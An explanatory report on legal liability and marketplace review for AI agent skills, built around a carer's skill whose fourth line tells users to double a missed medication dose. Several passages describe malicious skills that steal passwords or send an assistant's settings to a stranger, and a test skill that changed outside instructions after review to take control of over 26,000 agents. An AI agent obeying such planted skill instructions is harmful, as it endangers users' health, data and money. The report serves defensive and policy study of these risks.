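**Is a skill software?** The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers software but not information. It treats software as a product because software can cause damage "through its execution". It counts the contents of media files and e-books as information, along with "the mere source code of software".

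SKILL.md is hard to classify. A person can read it like a leaflet, but the man's assistant acted on it even though he never read line 4. One could argue that it is software because it controls what a machine does, and the argument is stronger when the skill includes scripts.

The best argument on the other side is *VI v Krone-Verlag*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the inaccurate advice had nothing to do with the printed paper as an object. A court could treat the carer's four lines as the same kind of mistake in a new format. It could also reject the comparison because the skill, unlike a newspaper, sends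 reminders.

**Can the host maker be liable instead?** A manufacturer is also liable for a defective component within its control, and a component can be "any item, whether tangible or intangible". The EU's notes cite the traffic data in a navigation system as a service that can count as a component. A text-only skill might therefore make a host defective even if the skill isn't a product in its own right.

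A host's maker is liable for a component only if it supplied the component or consented to someone else adding it. Making it possible to add other people's components isn't enough, and neither is recommending certain brands. Under this test, the maker of a host that only lets users install folders from the internet should not be liable. The case against Anthropic would be stronger for a skill in its directory, because by default one of its reviewers publishes each version. No court has yet decided how much review amounts to consent.

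**Can the model developer be liable?** When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with it. Model developers know that people install skills written by strangers. A claimant could argue that a model shouldn't tell a user to take a double dose just because a skill contains that instruction. The developer would reply that no model catches every dangerous instruction, and that it couldn't know which medicine the user took.

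To help injured people prove their case, a court can order a company to disclose what it knows. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume that a defect existed, or that it caused the harm, once the claimant has shown that this is likely. The company can rebut the presumption. A court may also reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so a defendant could argue that the man should have read the four lines before installing them.

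The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction of data that the victim doesn't use for work, but not purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. If a skill led an agent to delete somebody's family photographs, the owner could claim the cost of recovering them. Somebody whose savings disappeared after a skill stole a password would probably have to rely on a different law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that businesses selling agents under their own brand are likewise liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money.

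The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A free skill can still be commercial, for example if the author supplies it in exchange for personal data and uses that data for other purposes. If a business builds an amateur's open-source component into its own product, the business, not the amateur, can be liable for defects in the component.

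A hobbyist who publishes a skill and earns nothing from it is therefore almost certainly outside the directive. OpenClaw is probably outside it too, because it is free software from a nonprofit, although a claimant could argue otherwise because companies supply its staff and infrastructure.

### The marketplace's duties in the EU

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, a company that stores other people's content isn't liable for illegal content if it doesn't know about it and acts quickly once it does. A marketplace doesn't lose this protection by scanning skills voluntarily, and the EU can't require it to monitor everything it hosts. It's less certain how the law applies to an index that stores only links. ClawHub, which is supported by donations, might argue that it falls outside the law because the law covers services that are normally provided for payment.

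Every hosting service must let people report illegal content electronically. A report establishes that the service knows about the content only if a careful operator could tell it was illegal without a detailed legal examination. A report that a skill steals passwords would probably meet this test. A pharmacist's report about the double dose might not, because dangerous advice isn't necessarily illegal and the risk depends on the medicine.

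Marketplaces that let consumers buy from traders must collect each trader's name, address, contact details and proof of identity before the trader can sell. Marketplace operators with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are generally exempt. The duty also doesn't cover private individuals who give skills away.

The Digital Services Act normally protects a marketplace from having to pay for an author's mistake. Under the Product Liability Directive, a marketplace where consumers buy from traders can become liable if all of the following are true:

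- It presents the skill in a way that would lead an average consumer to think it came from the marketplace itself, or from a trader under its control.
- The injured person can't identify a responsible business in the EU.
- The marketplace fails to name one within a month of being asked.

### Cybersecurity rules and the AI Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software that businesses supply. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a weakness in its product must give an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties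 Start September 11, 2026* (2026) adds that the first two deadlines run from when an initial assessment makes the manufacturer reasonably certain of the exploitation. Manufacturers must also tell affected users. Most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

These duties could cover a company that sells a host if a malicious skill exploited a flaw in the host. They probably don't cover a text-only skill, because the Act defines software as computer code. The Act also doesn't cover hobbyists who make no money from what they publish. Hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself make a marketplace a supplier. The OpenClaw Foundation could count as an "open-source software steward", a body that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers. The European Commission adopted guidance on the Act in July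 2026, but Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding.

None of this would help with the medication schedule, since a wrong dose isn't a security weakness.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, places most of its duties on "providers", who develop an AI system or model and supply it under their own name. A skill alone isn't a model, and four lines of text probably aren't an AI system. Publishing a skill doesn't make the author the provider of the underlying model either. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and a skill involves no training.

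An author could become a provider in two other ways. A company that packages a host, a model and its own skills as "Acme Care Assistant" would be the provider of that system. Someone can also become a provider by changing an existing system's purpose so that it becomes "high-risk", a category that includes systems for screening job applicants. A skill that ranks applicants might do this. But the author only publishes the instructions, while the employer installs them and uses them on applicants, and the Act doesn't clearly settle which of the two has changed the system's purpose.

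Health skills may also come under the EU's rules on medical devices. Ordinary reminders generally don't, but software that recommends a treatment for a particular patient can. EU guidance on these rules defines software as a set of instructions that processes input data and creates output data, and a SKILL.md might fit that definition. If so, a business would need to show that the carer's schedule was safe before selling it, and the AI Act's high-risk rules could apply as well.

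### The position in the United States

**Section 230**, a 1996 law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The closest case on marketplaces is *Diep v. Apple*, a 2024 federal appeals court decision. Users had downloaded a fake cryptocurrency wallet from Apple's App Store and lost their money. The court held that Section 230 barred claims over Apple's distribution of the app. It did not bar claims about Apple's own statements that the store was safe, but the users hadn't set out those claims in enough detail. The decision doesn't bind later courts, though it fits skill marketplaces well.

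By the same reasoning, ClawHub would have a good defence for hosting the carer's text, but a weaker one for its own "Pass" label. A claimant would still have to show that the label was misleading, which would be hard if ClawHub had said only that it found no visible issue above low risk.

Section 230 doesn't protect the author, who wrote the text. It may not protect a host maker or model developer either, because the law defines an information provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content. When an assistant turns line 4 into a personal reminder to take two tablets, its maker has arguably helped create that message. An assistant that deletes files or spends money isn't publishing. But the law also protects makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a host maker could argue that an assistant does this. No appeals court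 appears to have decided the question for an agent acting on a skill.

In product liability cases, American courts have long hesitated to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The court held that the information in the book wasn't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. But it suggested that software might be a product, and it distinguished earlier cases in which courts had treated air navigation charts as products. A skill resembles both the encyclopedia and the charts in some ways.

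In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed a mother's product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, whose users create chatbot characters for others to talk to. She had sued after her son's suicide. The court treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in it. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed that distinction. If other courts adopted it, letting any skill schedule medicine reminders without a check might count as a design defect in the host's service, while the carer's advice, as an idea, would not be treated as part of a product.

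The man could also sue the carer for negligence. He would have to persuade a court that she owed a duty of care to a stranger who downloaded her notes for free, and free-speech objections would make that harder.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and states have similar consumer protection laws. Bouzoukas suggests that the FTC and state attorneys general could use these laws to enforce standards for marketplaces. The FTC has already acted over exaggerated claims about AI expertise, finalising an order in 2025 against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work was as good as a human lawyer's. A company that sold a medication skill as "pharmacist-approved" when no pharmacist had seen it would risk a similar order. A hobbyist who made no such claim and earned nothing would be an unlikely target.

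**Frontier-developer laws.** California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Running a skill marketplace doesn't bring a company under this law. Anthropic and OpenAI may be covered because of the models they train, but the law's safety frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and not with harm on the scale of one man's double dose.

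### The medication schedule, free and paid

Suppose the carer and the man both live in Germany. She publishes her skill on ClawHub for free on 10 December 2026. He installs it in OpenClaw, takes the double dose, faints and breaks his wrist.

Suppose instead that a German company sells a version of the same skill for €5 a month through a marketplace that handles the payments. The company advertises the skill as suitable for any medicine but leaves line 4 unchanged.

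| Rule | Free skill from the carer | Paid skill from the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | Doesn't apply to her | Applies if the skill counts as software |
| Fault-based national law | The man must prove that she was careless | The same, but a court may expect more care from a business |
| Contract and consumer law | Probably no contract for him to rely on | He can demand a skill that matches its description |
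| Digital Services Act | ClawHub, if covered, must accept reports; she isn't a trader | The marketplace must identify the seller, unless it is small |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Doesn't apply to her | Doesn't cover a wrong dose |
| AI Act | She isn't a provider | Probably not a provider, unless it sells a whole assistant or the skill makes one high-risk |
| Medical device rules | Unlikely to apply to a hobbyist | May apply if the skill recommends doses |

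In the free case, the man may have nobody he can sue without proving fault. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover the carer and probably doesn't cover OpenClaw, and ClawHub isn't a seller. If he pays for a commercial model, its developer may be the only party the directive covers, and he would have to argue that the model itself was defective. If he runs a free model on his own computer, he may not have that claim either.

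He can still sue the carer under Germany's ordinary fault-based liability law, which the directive leaves in place. Telling strangers to double a missed dose of any medicine is arguably careless. But a ClawHub listing may show only a username, so he would need to find out who she is, and she would need enough money to pay him.

The man is in a better position if he paid for the skill, but the company could still argue that it sold text rather than software. People also pay for e-books, and the directive treats their contents as information. EU consumer rules on digital content avoid this problem because they cover text as well as programs. They require a seller to supply what it promised. The man could demand a correction or his money back, because a schedule that doubles doses isn't suitable for any medicine. Compensation for his wrist would depend on German law.

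If the man lived in the United States, the carer would still be easier to name as a defendant, but a claim against the carer would be harder to win. ClawHub could rely on Section 230 if the skill was free. The company could face false advertising claims, and perhaps product liability claims if the court saw the skill as more like a navigation chart than a mushroom book.

The law is clearest about deliberate harm. Anyone who publishes a skill to steal passwords commits a crime in both the EU and the United States, even if the skill is free. The victims' main problem is finding the attacker. An honest amateur like the carer might come forward as soon as she heard about the injury, but it would be uncertain whether she owed anything.

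### The argument over amateur authors

The main argument for holding amateurs liable is that they can prevent the harm most easily. The carer could have taken a few minutes to look at a medicine leaflet or replace line 4 with "ask a pharmacist". Hundreds of people may download the skill, and probably none of them could check it as easily. If she owes nothing, the injured man bears the whole loss from her mistake. Liability might also make authors more careful to describe the limits of their skills. Fewer than a third of the health skills in Xu and colleagues' study included such a description.

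The argument against holding authors liable is that a small chance of a ruinous claim would stop people from sharing useful work. An author who earns nothing from a skill has no income from it to pay for insurance or legal advice, and can't control which model or host people use with it. Careful people would probably stop publishing first, because they think about such risks. Attackers, who already ignore the criminal law, would carry on. heise online's *Update for liability law* gives a similar reason for the German bill's open-source exemption, which was meant to keep incalculable liability risks from stifling innovation in the open-source community.

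Strict liability seems a poor fit for amateurs because it works best when a business can spread the cost of injuries over its sales, and a free skill has no sales. The Singapore group also worried that strict liability could have no clear limit and encourage other people to take less care. Liability for carelessness is easier to defend because it doesn't hold an author liable for a reasonable mistake. It would also treat somebody who wrote a bad line about blood-pressure tablets differently from somebody whose recipe skill suggested too much salt.

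Either kind of liability can deter only authors who know about it, and a person who shares a text file may never think about the law. No study seems to have measured whether the risk of being sued changes what skill authors publish. The EU has in effect chosen the middle course, in which non-commercial authors face no strict liability but ordinary fault rules still apply. Some injured people will therefore get nothing. The directive allows but doesn't require governments to compensate them through special schemes.

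A hobbyist can also lose some of this protection by contract. If the carer submitted her schedule to Anthropic's directory and Anthropic had to compensate the man, Anthropic could try to recover the money from her under the indemnity she had accepted. She might be able to challenge that clause as unfair. The directive, by contrast, expressly allows a large manufacturer to agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software supplier.

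## Open publishing, prior review and other proposed rules

The man with the broken wrist may get no compensation under the law, so it matters what marketplaces do to prevent harm. Under open publishing, almost anyone can list a skill and the operator removes bad ones later. Prior review requires the operator to approve a skill before anyone can install it. ClawHub began 2026 close to open publishing but has moved towards prior review, with its software now checking each release before listing it. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a person should check each release too.

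### The case for open publishing

OpenClaw is the most prominent supporter of open publishing. In a February post for OpenClaw, Peter Steinberger, security adviser Jamieson O'Reilly and VirusTotal's Bernardo Quintero wrote that suspicious skills would stay available with a warning, "for transparency". OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*, from May, adds the goal of letting skill authors recover from false positives.

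Prior review mostly delays authors who have done nothing wrong. If ESET's estimate that 0.33% of skills are malicious is right, it delays about 300 harmless skills for each malicious one. It can also delay corrections. After a pharmacist has told the carer about the error in line 4, people keep installing version 1.0.0 while the corrected version 1.0.1 waits for review.

A slow or demanding review process probably hurts amateurs most. A company can assign somebody to answer reviewers' questions, but an amateur might give up after the first one. OpenAI's original ChatGPT plugins required review, and few developers or users adopted them. This is weak evidence against review because Li and colleagues attribute the low uptake to the programming expertise plugins required and their limited functions.

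Prior review also gives operators power over competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell assistants and run directories, so either could reject a skill that sends users to a rival's service. No such case seems to be publicly known, but rejections leave little public record, whereas users may notice when a popular skill disappears. Open publishing doesn't remove this power, since an operator can still favour its own products in search results. The risk is smaller where people can install skills from elsewhere, as they can in OpenClaw and Claude.

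### The case for review before listing

Li and colleagues want marketplaces to review every skill before publication, which they call the most direct defence against lookalike names and manipulated rankings. The security company Trail of Bits already does this on a small scale. Its staff review the code of everything in its public collection because, according to the company's *Curated Skills Marketplace*, "the ecosystem has no built-in quality gate".

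The main argument is that removal often comes too late. The campaign that Zenity Labs reported in August had run throughout July. Li and colleagues note that the platforms removed the skills within twelve hours of hearing about them, but the skills already had more than 1.7 million installations (some of which may predate the harmful code). A faster response would have helped little, because nobody had noticed the problem for weeks.

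A skill's popularity doesn't protect its users. Meller (2026), in *From magic to malware*, a post for the password-manager company 1Password, reports that the most-downloaded skill on ClawHub in early February delivered password-stealing software. Meller tells anyone who runs a skill registry: "You are operating an app store. Assume it will be abused." The post asks operators to review the top-ranked skills, but not every skill.

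Like scanning, prior review covers a skill only as it is when checked. In June, researchers at AIR Security placed a test skill in a community collection after its maintainers had reviewed it, and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. According to Li and colleagues, every scanner also passed the skill. Its files were harmless, but the harm came from outside material that changed after the review. The same researchers found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills, or about one in eight, relied on outside instructions that somebody could change.

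### How much work review would take

ClawHub gained 31,776 listings in the 91 days to 22 June 2026, or about 349 a day. Suppose a person spends 15 minutes on each one:

349 × 15 minutes ≈ 87 hours a day

That would take about 11 reviewers each day, working eight-hour shifts. Because skills also arrive at weekends, ClawHub would need about 15 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays.

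The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the assumed 15 minutes per skill. At five minutes per skill, four reviewers a day would be enough, but at an hour it would take 44. A reviewer can read the carer's four lines in a minute, whereas a skill with several scripts could take all morning.

The estimate also leaves out some of the work. The 31,776 is a net change, so it doesn't count skills that were published and then removed before the end of the period. It doesn't count updates either. Xiong and Zhang found that 41% of June's listings had more than one version, which means at least 27,000 updates over the registry's life.

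Scanning with a language model costs far less than human review. Yang and colleagues measured prices of $0.0004 to $0.55 per skill in November, so scanning 349 skills a day would cost between $0.14 and $193. The human reviewers would cost about $4,400 a day at an assumed $50 an hour.

A marketplace could also combine the two by having people read only the skills that the scanner flags. If the scanner wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless skills, as the best one in the November test did, reviewers would have about 22 false alarms a day, or five and a half hours of work. If it flagged 45.8% of skills, the rate at which SkillSpector has advised against installing real ClawHub listings, they would have 40 hours of work a day. A marketplace with corporate backing could manage either workload. But nobody would read the malicious skills that the scanner missed, and the carer's schedule would probably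 go unread too.

### What happened at WordPress

The best-documented example of human review on this scale is the plugin directory run by WordPress, which makes software for building websites. Plugins are programs that add features to a website, and a team reviews each new one before listing it. WordPress' *A Year in the Plugins Team* (2026) reports 12,713 reviews in 2025, or about 35 a day, which is a tenth of the number of skills ClawHub's reviewers would have had to review.

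The WordPress plugins team aims to give every plugin a first review within a week. This became harder as submissions rose from about 150 a week in 2024 to 500 in 2026. HostingAdvice, a trade site, links the rise to the ease of writing plugins with AI. WordPress' *Plugins Team* (2026) shows 4,770 plugins in the queue in early May. Of these, 3,750 were waiting for their authors to reply and about 1,020 for the team. Much of the delay in prior review may therefore come from authors who make changes slowly or never make them.

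Two of the team's measures seem to have worked. In 2023, reviewers were correcting the same three or four errors in more than 95% of plugins, according to WordPress's *Turning the Tide*, so they began asking authors to check for these errors first. Since September 2024, submissions have gone through an automatic check, which WordPress (2025) credits with a 41% drop in issues at approval. The team also recruited more reviewers, and WordPress's *Update on the status of the team* (2026) describes their work as essential to keeping the queue stable. These are WordPress's own accounts, and they cover speed and common errors, not how many harmful plugins got through.

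To check later versions, WordPress has since introduced an AI reviewer called Gandalf and a 24-hour wait before automatic updates reach websites. Matt Mullenweg, WordPress's co-founder, thinks Gandalf could eventually cut the wait to minutes. Authors can appeal a finding to the team, but WordPress warns that publishing a changed version is almost always faster than waiting for a person to consider the appeal. Authors may therefore change things that weren't wrong.

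Evidence from app stores is thinner. According to NativeFirst, a developers' blog, Apple said in March 2026 that it processes 90% of submissions within 48 hours. In *“Waiting for Review” taking weeks recently?* (2026), one developer describes a wait of nearly four weeks. Both can be true, since that developer's submission could be among the other 10%. For browser extensions, Li and colleagues cite research on Google Chrome that found systematic limits to human review at scale.

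### Six narrower proposals

Few people propose prior review alone. The other proposals differ in whether they would help with malicious skills or with honest mistakes:

| Proposal | Effect on malicious skills | Effect on honest mistakes | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified author identity | Makes it harder to return after a ban | Makes the author easier to reach | OpenAI's directory |
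| Declared permissions that the host enforces | Limits what a skill can reach | Can prevent some accidents, but not bad advice | Hosts set their own limits; the standard has no binding declarations |
| Signed and fixed versions | Reveal tampering and block silent changes | None, and may preserve a mistake | NVIDIA signs its skills; GitHub's tool can fix a version |
| Human review ordered by risk | Directs reviewers to likely threats | Helps only if reviewers look for mistakes | ClawHub, in part |
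| Expert review of health, legal and financial skills | Little | The most direct remedy | Not a requirement at any of the marketplaces compared earlier |
| Labels giving the check, the checker and the date | Discourage misplaced trust | Can show that nobody has checked the advice | Tenable and NVIDIA |

### Verified identity

Li and colleagues suggest that marketplaces tie each publisher's name to a verified identity. They report that the attackers behind the February campaign used only twelve accounts, one of which published 677 of the 1,184 malicious skills. Nothing distinguished these accounts beforehand from those of honest newcomers. If publishers had to prove who they were, an attacker would need a new identity after each ban.

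ClawHub has a limited version of this. If a plugin's name includes an organisation's name, OpenClaw requires the plugin to be published from that organisation's account, and the owner of a brand can claim its name by giving public proof. These rules make it harder to impersonate a company, but they don't establish who is behind an ordinary account.

Much of the burden would fall on honest amateurs. The carer would have to show identity documents to share four lines of text, and somebody writing about their own illness may have a good reason not to use their real name. A marketplace could reduce this problem by keeping the name private and showing only that it had checked it. An injured user could then ask a court for the name.

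Attackers can still steal a verified author's account, and a verified name doesn't show that its owner knows anything about medicines. A badge next to the carer's name might even lead people to trust her advice more than they should.

### Permissions that bind

Under this proposal, an author would list the files, tools and internet addresses that a skill needs, and the host would block everything else. ChatGPT plugins are a precedent for the technical part, because their formal descriptions limited what the plugins could do, although plugins could do much less than skills.

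*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes SkillFortify, a tool that checks whether a skill's files could use more access than the skill declares. In a test on 540 skills, half of them malicious, it flagged none of the harmless ones, but its published scores imply that it missed 20 of the 270 malicious ones. The paper also gives a mathematical proof that a skill rated safe can't exceed its declared access, though the proof covers only behaviour that the tool's model represents. Enforcement by the host is more important than inspection, because no inspection can predict everything that a skill's text will lead an agent to do. The paper offers a design for host enforcement but hasn't implemented it.

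Skill authors would have to declare needs that they now leave unstated, and some skills, such as one that edits any document on a computer, need so much access that a declaration would barely restrict them. Host makers would also have to agree on what each field means, because only some now act on the optional field for permitted tools. Li and colleagues propose tests to check that hosts comply, but the foundation that maintains the standard can't make companies adopt it.

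Users may also approve whatever a skill requests, as people often did in Yan's experiment. Li and colleagues say the same habit undermined early versions of Android's permission system. A host can avoid some of the fatigue from permission prompts by enforcing the declared limits silently and asking users only when an update requests more. Meller adds that permissions should expire and users should be able to withdraw them.

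None of this would stop the carer's reminders, because she would have declared them.

### Signed and fixed versions

A digital signature lets a user check who released a skill and whether anyone has changed it since. NVIDIA signs the skills in its catalogue, and each signature covers every file in the skill's folder. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, a strict check should fail if somebody has added a file. But the example command in NVIDIA's announcement ignores unsigned files, so a user who copied it would probably not learn about an added file.

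Li and colleagues go further and suggest that a user's approval should cover only the exact files the user approved, so any change would require a new approval. This would have protected people who installed a harmless copy in July and later received a harmful update, unless they approved the update too. Because frequent requests would annoy people, Li and colleagues suggest asking again only when a change is large enough to matter. That threshold is hard to set for plain text, where removing two words can reverse the advice, as when "do not add it to the next one" becomes "add it to the next one".

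Signing a skill, fixing its version and fixing the versions of any outside software its scripts use all take authors little effort, particularly if publishing tools do it automatically. But a signature doesn't show that a skill is safe, and it doesn't cover web pages that the skill loads. Fixed versions also don't receive corrections, so users would need some way to learn that an installed version is unsafe. Li and colleagues note that the standard doesn't define one. OpenClaw partly provides this for skills from ClawHub by looking up their current verdicts.

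### Human review in order of risk

If people can't read every skill, Meller would have them start with the most popular. At 15 minutes each, one person could read the top 1% of ClawHub's June listings in about four weeks. That is about 650 skills, which account for a fifth of all downloads. The top 10% would take about 41 weeks.

Xiong and Zhang propose ordering the review queue by their signs of privileged actions, once somebody has validated those signs. About 16,200 skills matched four or more of their rules, and one person would need roughly two years to read them. ClawHub already uses automated checks, abuse statistics and user reports. OpenClaw cautions that such a signal helps it decide what to review but doesn't prove abuse.

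This approach also doesn't rely on scanners alone to block skills. Xiong and Zhang cite earlier research in which malware detectors failed to meet the near-zero false-positive rate that software repository administrators required.

If a marketplace publishes the order in which it reviews skills, attackers can work around it. They could keep a skill just below the threshold or change it after its review. Reviewing popular skills first also leaves the first users of a new skill unprotected. A marketplace can partly address these problems by also reviewing a random sample and by reviewing popular skills again when they change. The medication schedule would come near the bottom of either queue because it is new and has no scripts.

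### Expert review

The obvious proposal for addressing the carer's mistake is to have a pharmacist read the skill. This may take less time than it sounds. Just under 1% of the ClawHub skills in Xu and colleagues' study were about health. If the same share applies to new listings, only about three of the 349 added each day would need reading. One clinician spending half an hour on each could also read the 307 existing skills that the researchers rated as able to affect clinical decisions in about four weeks. Comparable counts for legal and financial skills don't seem to exist.

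The marketplace first has to identify these skills. ClawHub's categories don't separate them from other skills, and if they did, an author could avoid a delay by choosing another category. A language model could sort the skills instead, as one did in Xu and colleagues' study.

Deciding what the expert's approval would mean is harder. A pharmacist can't know which medicines each user takes and might fear liability for approving a schedule that later hurts somebody. Experts also disagree, as those in the *MedSkillAudit* study did. The marketplace could ask the pharmacist to look only for instructions that are dangerous for a large group of people, rather than give full approval. The pharmacist would then ask the carer to replace line 4 with advice to check the leaflet or ask a pharmacist.

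Approval would also need an end date, because tax rules and medical guidance change.

Testing could catch some honest mistakes without an expert reading every file. Before NVIDIA publishes a skill, agents attempt a set of tasks with and without the skill, and NVIDIA compares their scores to measure its effect. NVIDIA explains that a skill can pass every security check and still make an agent perform worse. But NVIDIA asks the skill's author to supply the tasks. The carer might not think to include a missed dose, and if she did, she would probably mark "take two tablets" as the correct answer, so somebody who knows the subject would have to write the tests.

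### Labels that say what was checked

ClawHub's one-word audit labels don't show whether a person has read the skill. Xiong and Zhang suggest that a listing should identify the version and evidence behind a review, give its type and date, and make clear whether it was a metadata check, an automated scan or a human inspection. The carer's listing might then read:

> Version 1.0.0. Automated security scan by ClawHub, 28 November 2026: no concerns. No person has reviewed the medical advice.

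NVIDIA attaches a longer record, called a skill card, to each skill in its catalogue. The card lists the skill's owner, licence, dependencies, known limits and verification status in a machine-readable form. NVIDIA has published the template and a tool that fills in the required fields for a person to check. NVIDIA calls a skill "verified" when it has catalogued, scanned, evaluated, signed and documented it, but the term still needs explaining because users could easily take it to mean that the skill is safe. Li and colleagues make a similar point about catalogues that present scanned skills as vetted.

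Labels are easy to add because the marketplace already has most of the information. They prevent nothing by themselves, and nobody seems to have tested whether people read them. But a hospital or company could use them to set its computers to refuse any health skill without a dated human review. An agent that installs skills for its user could follow the same rule.

### Four layers of evidence

Xiong and Zhang recommend combining several of these measures without merging them into a single trust score. In their layered approach, each layer answers a different question. The table applies the layers to the medication schedule and to the weather skill that Koi found sending an assistant's settings file to a stranger:

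| Layer | Question | Weather skill | Medication schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata and origin | Who published this, and which version is it? | An account name | The carer's account name |
| Content review | What do the files tell the agent to do? | Send private settings to a stranger | Double a missed dose |
| Host limits | What can the agent do on this computer? | May block the file or the address | Allow reminders, including bad ones |
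| Monitoring and incident reports | What happened? | Data went to an unknown server | The user received a reminder to take two tablets |

A good result in one layer doesn't guarantee a good result in another. For example, the carer's listing could have complete metadata even if nobody had read line 4.

Monitoring is probably the least developed layer. Software that watches an agent needs a description of each skill's normal behaviour, and Li and colleagues note that none exists. They cite a test in which a skill on skills.sh sent a developer's whole project to an outside server and the agent's audit log stayed empty. User reports might be the most useful monitoring for the medication schedule, if ClawHub gave users a category for dangerous advice.

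Xiong and Zhang also propose a sequence of steps for marketplaces. A marketplace would first validate its data and label unreadable data "unknown" rather than "clean", which in June would have applied to 851 listings. It would then sort the queue using only tested signals, send unclear or high-stakes cases to people, and retest its tools as the collection changed. Retesting matters because a signal can stop working within months, as download counts did between March and June. Xiong and Zhang offer this sequence for future studies to evaluate, so it isn't yet known how much harm it would prevent.
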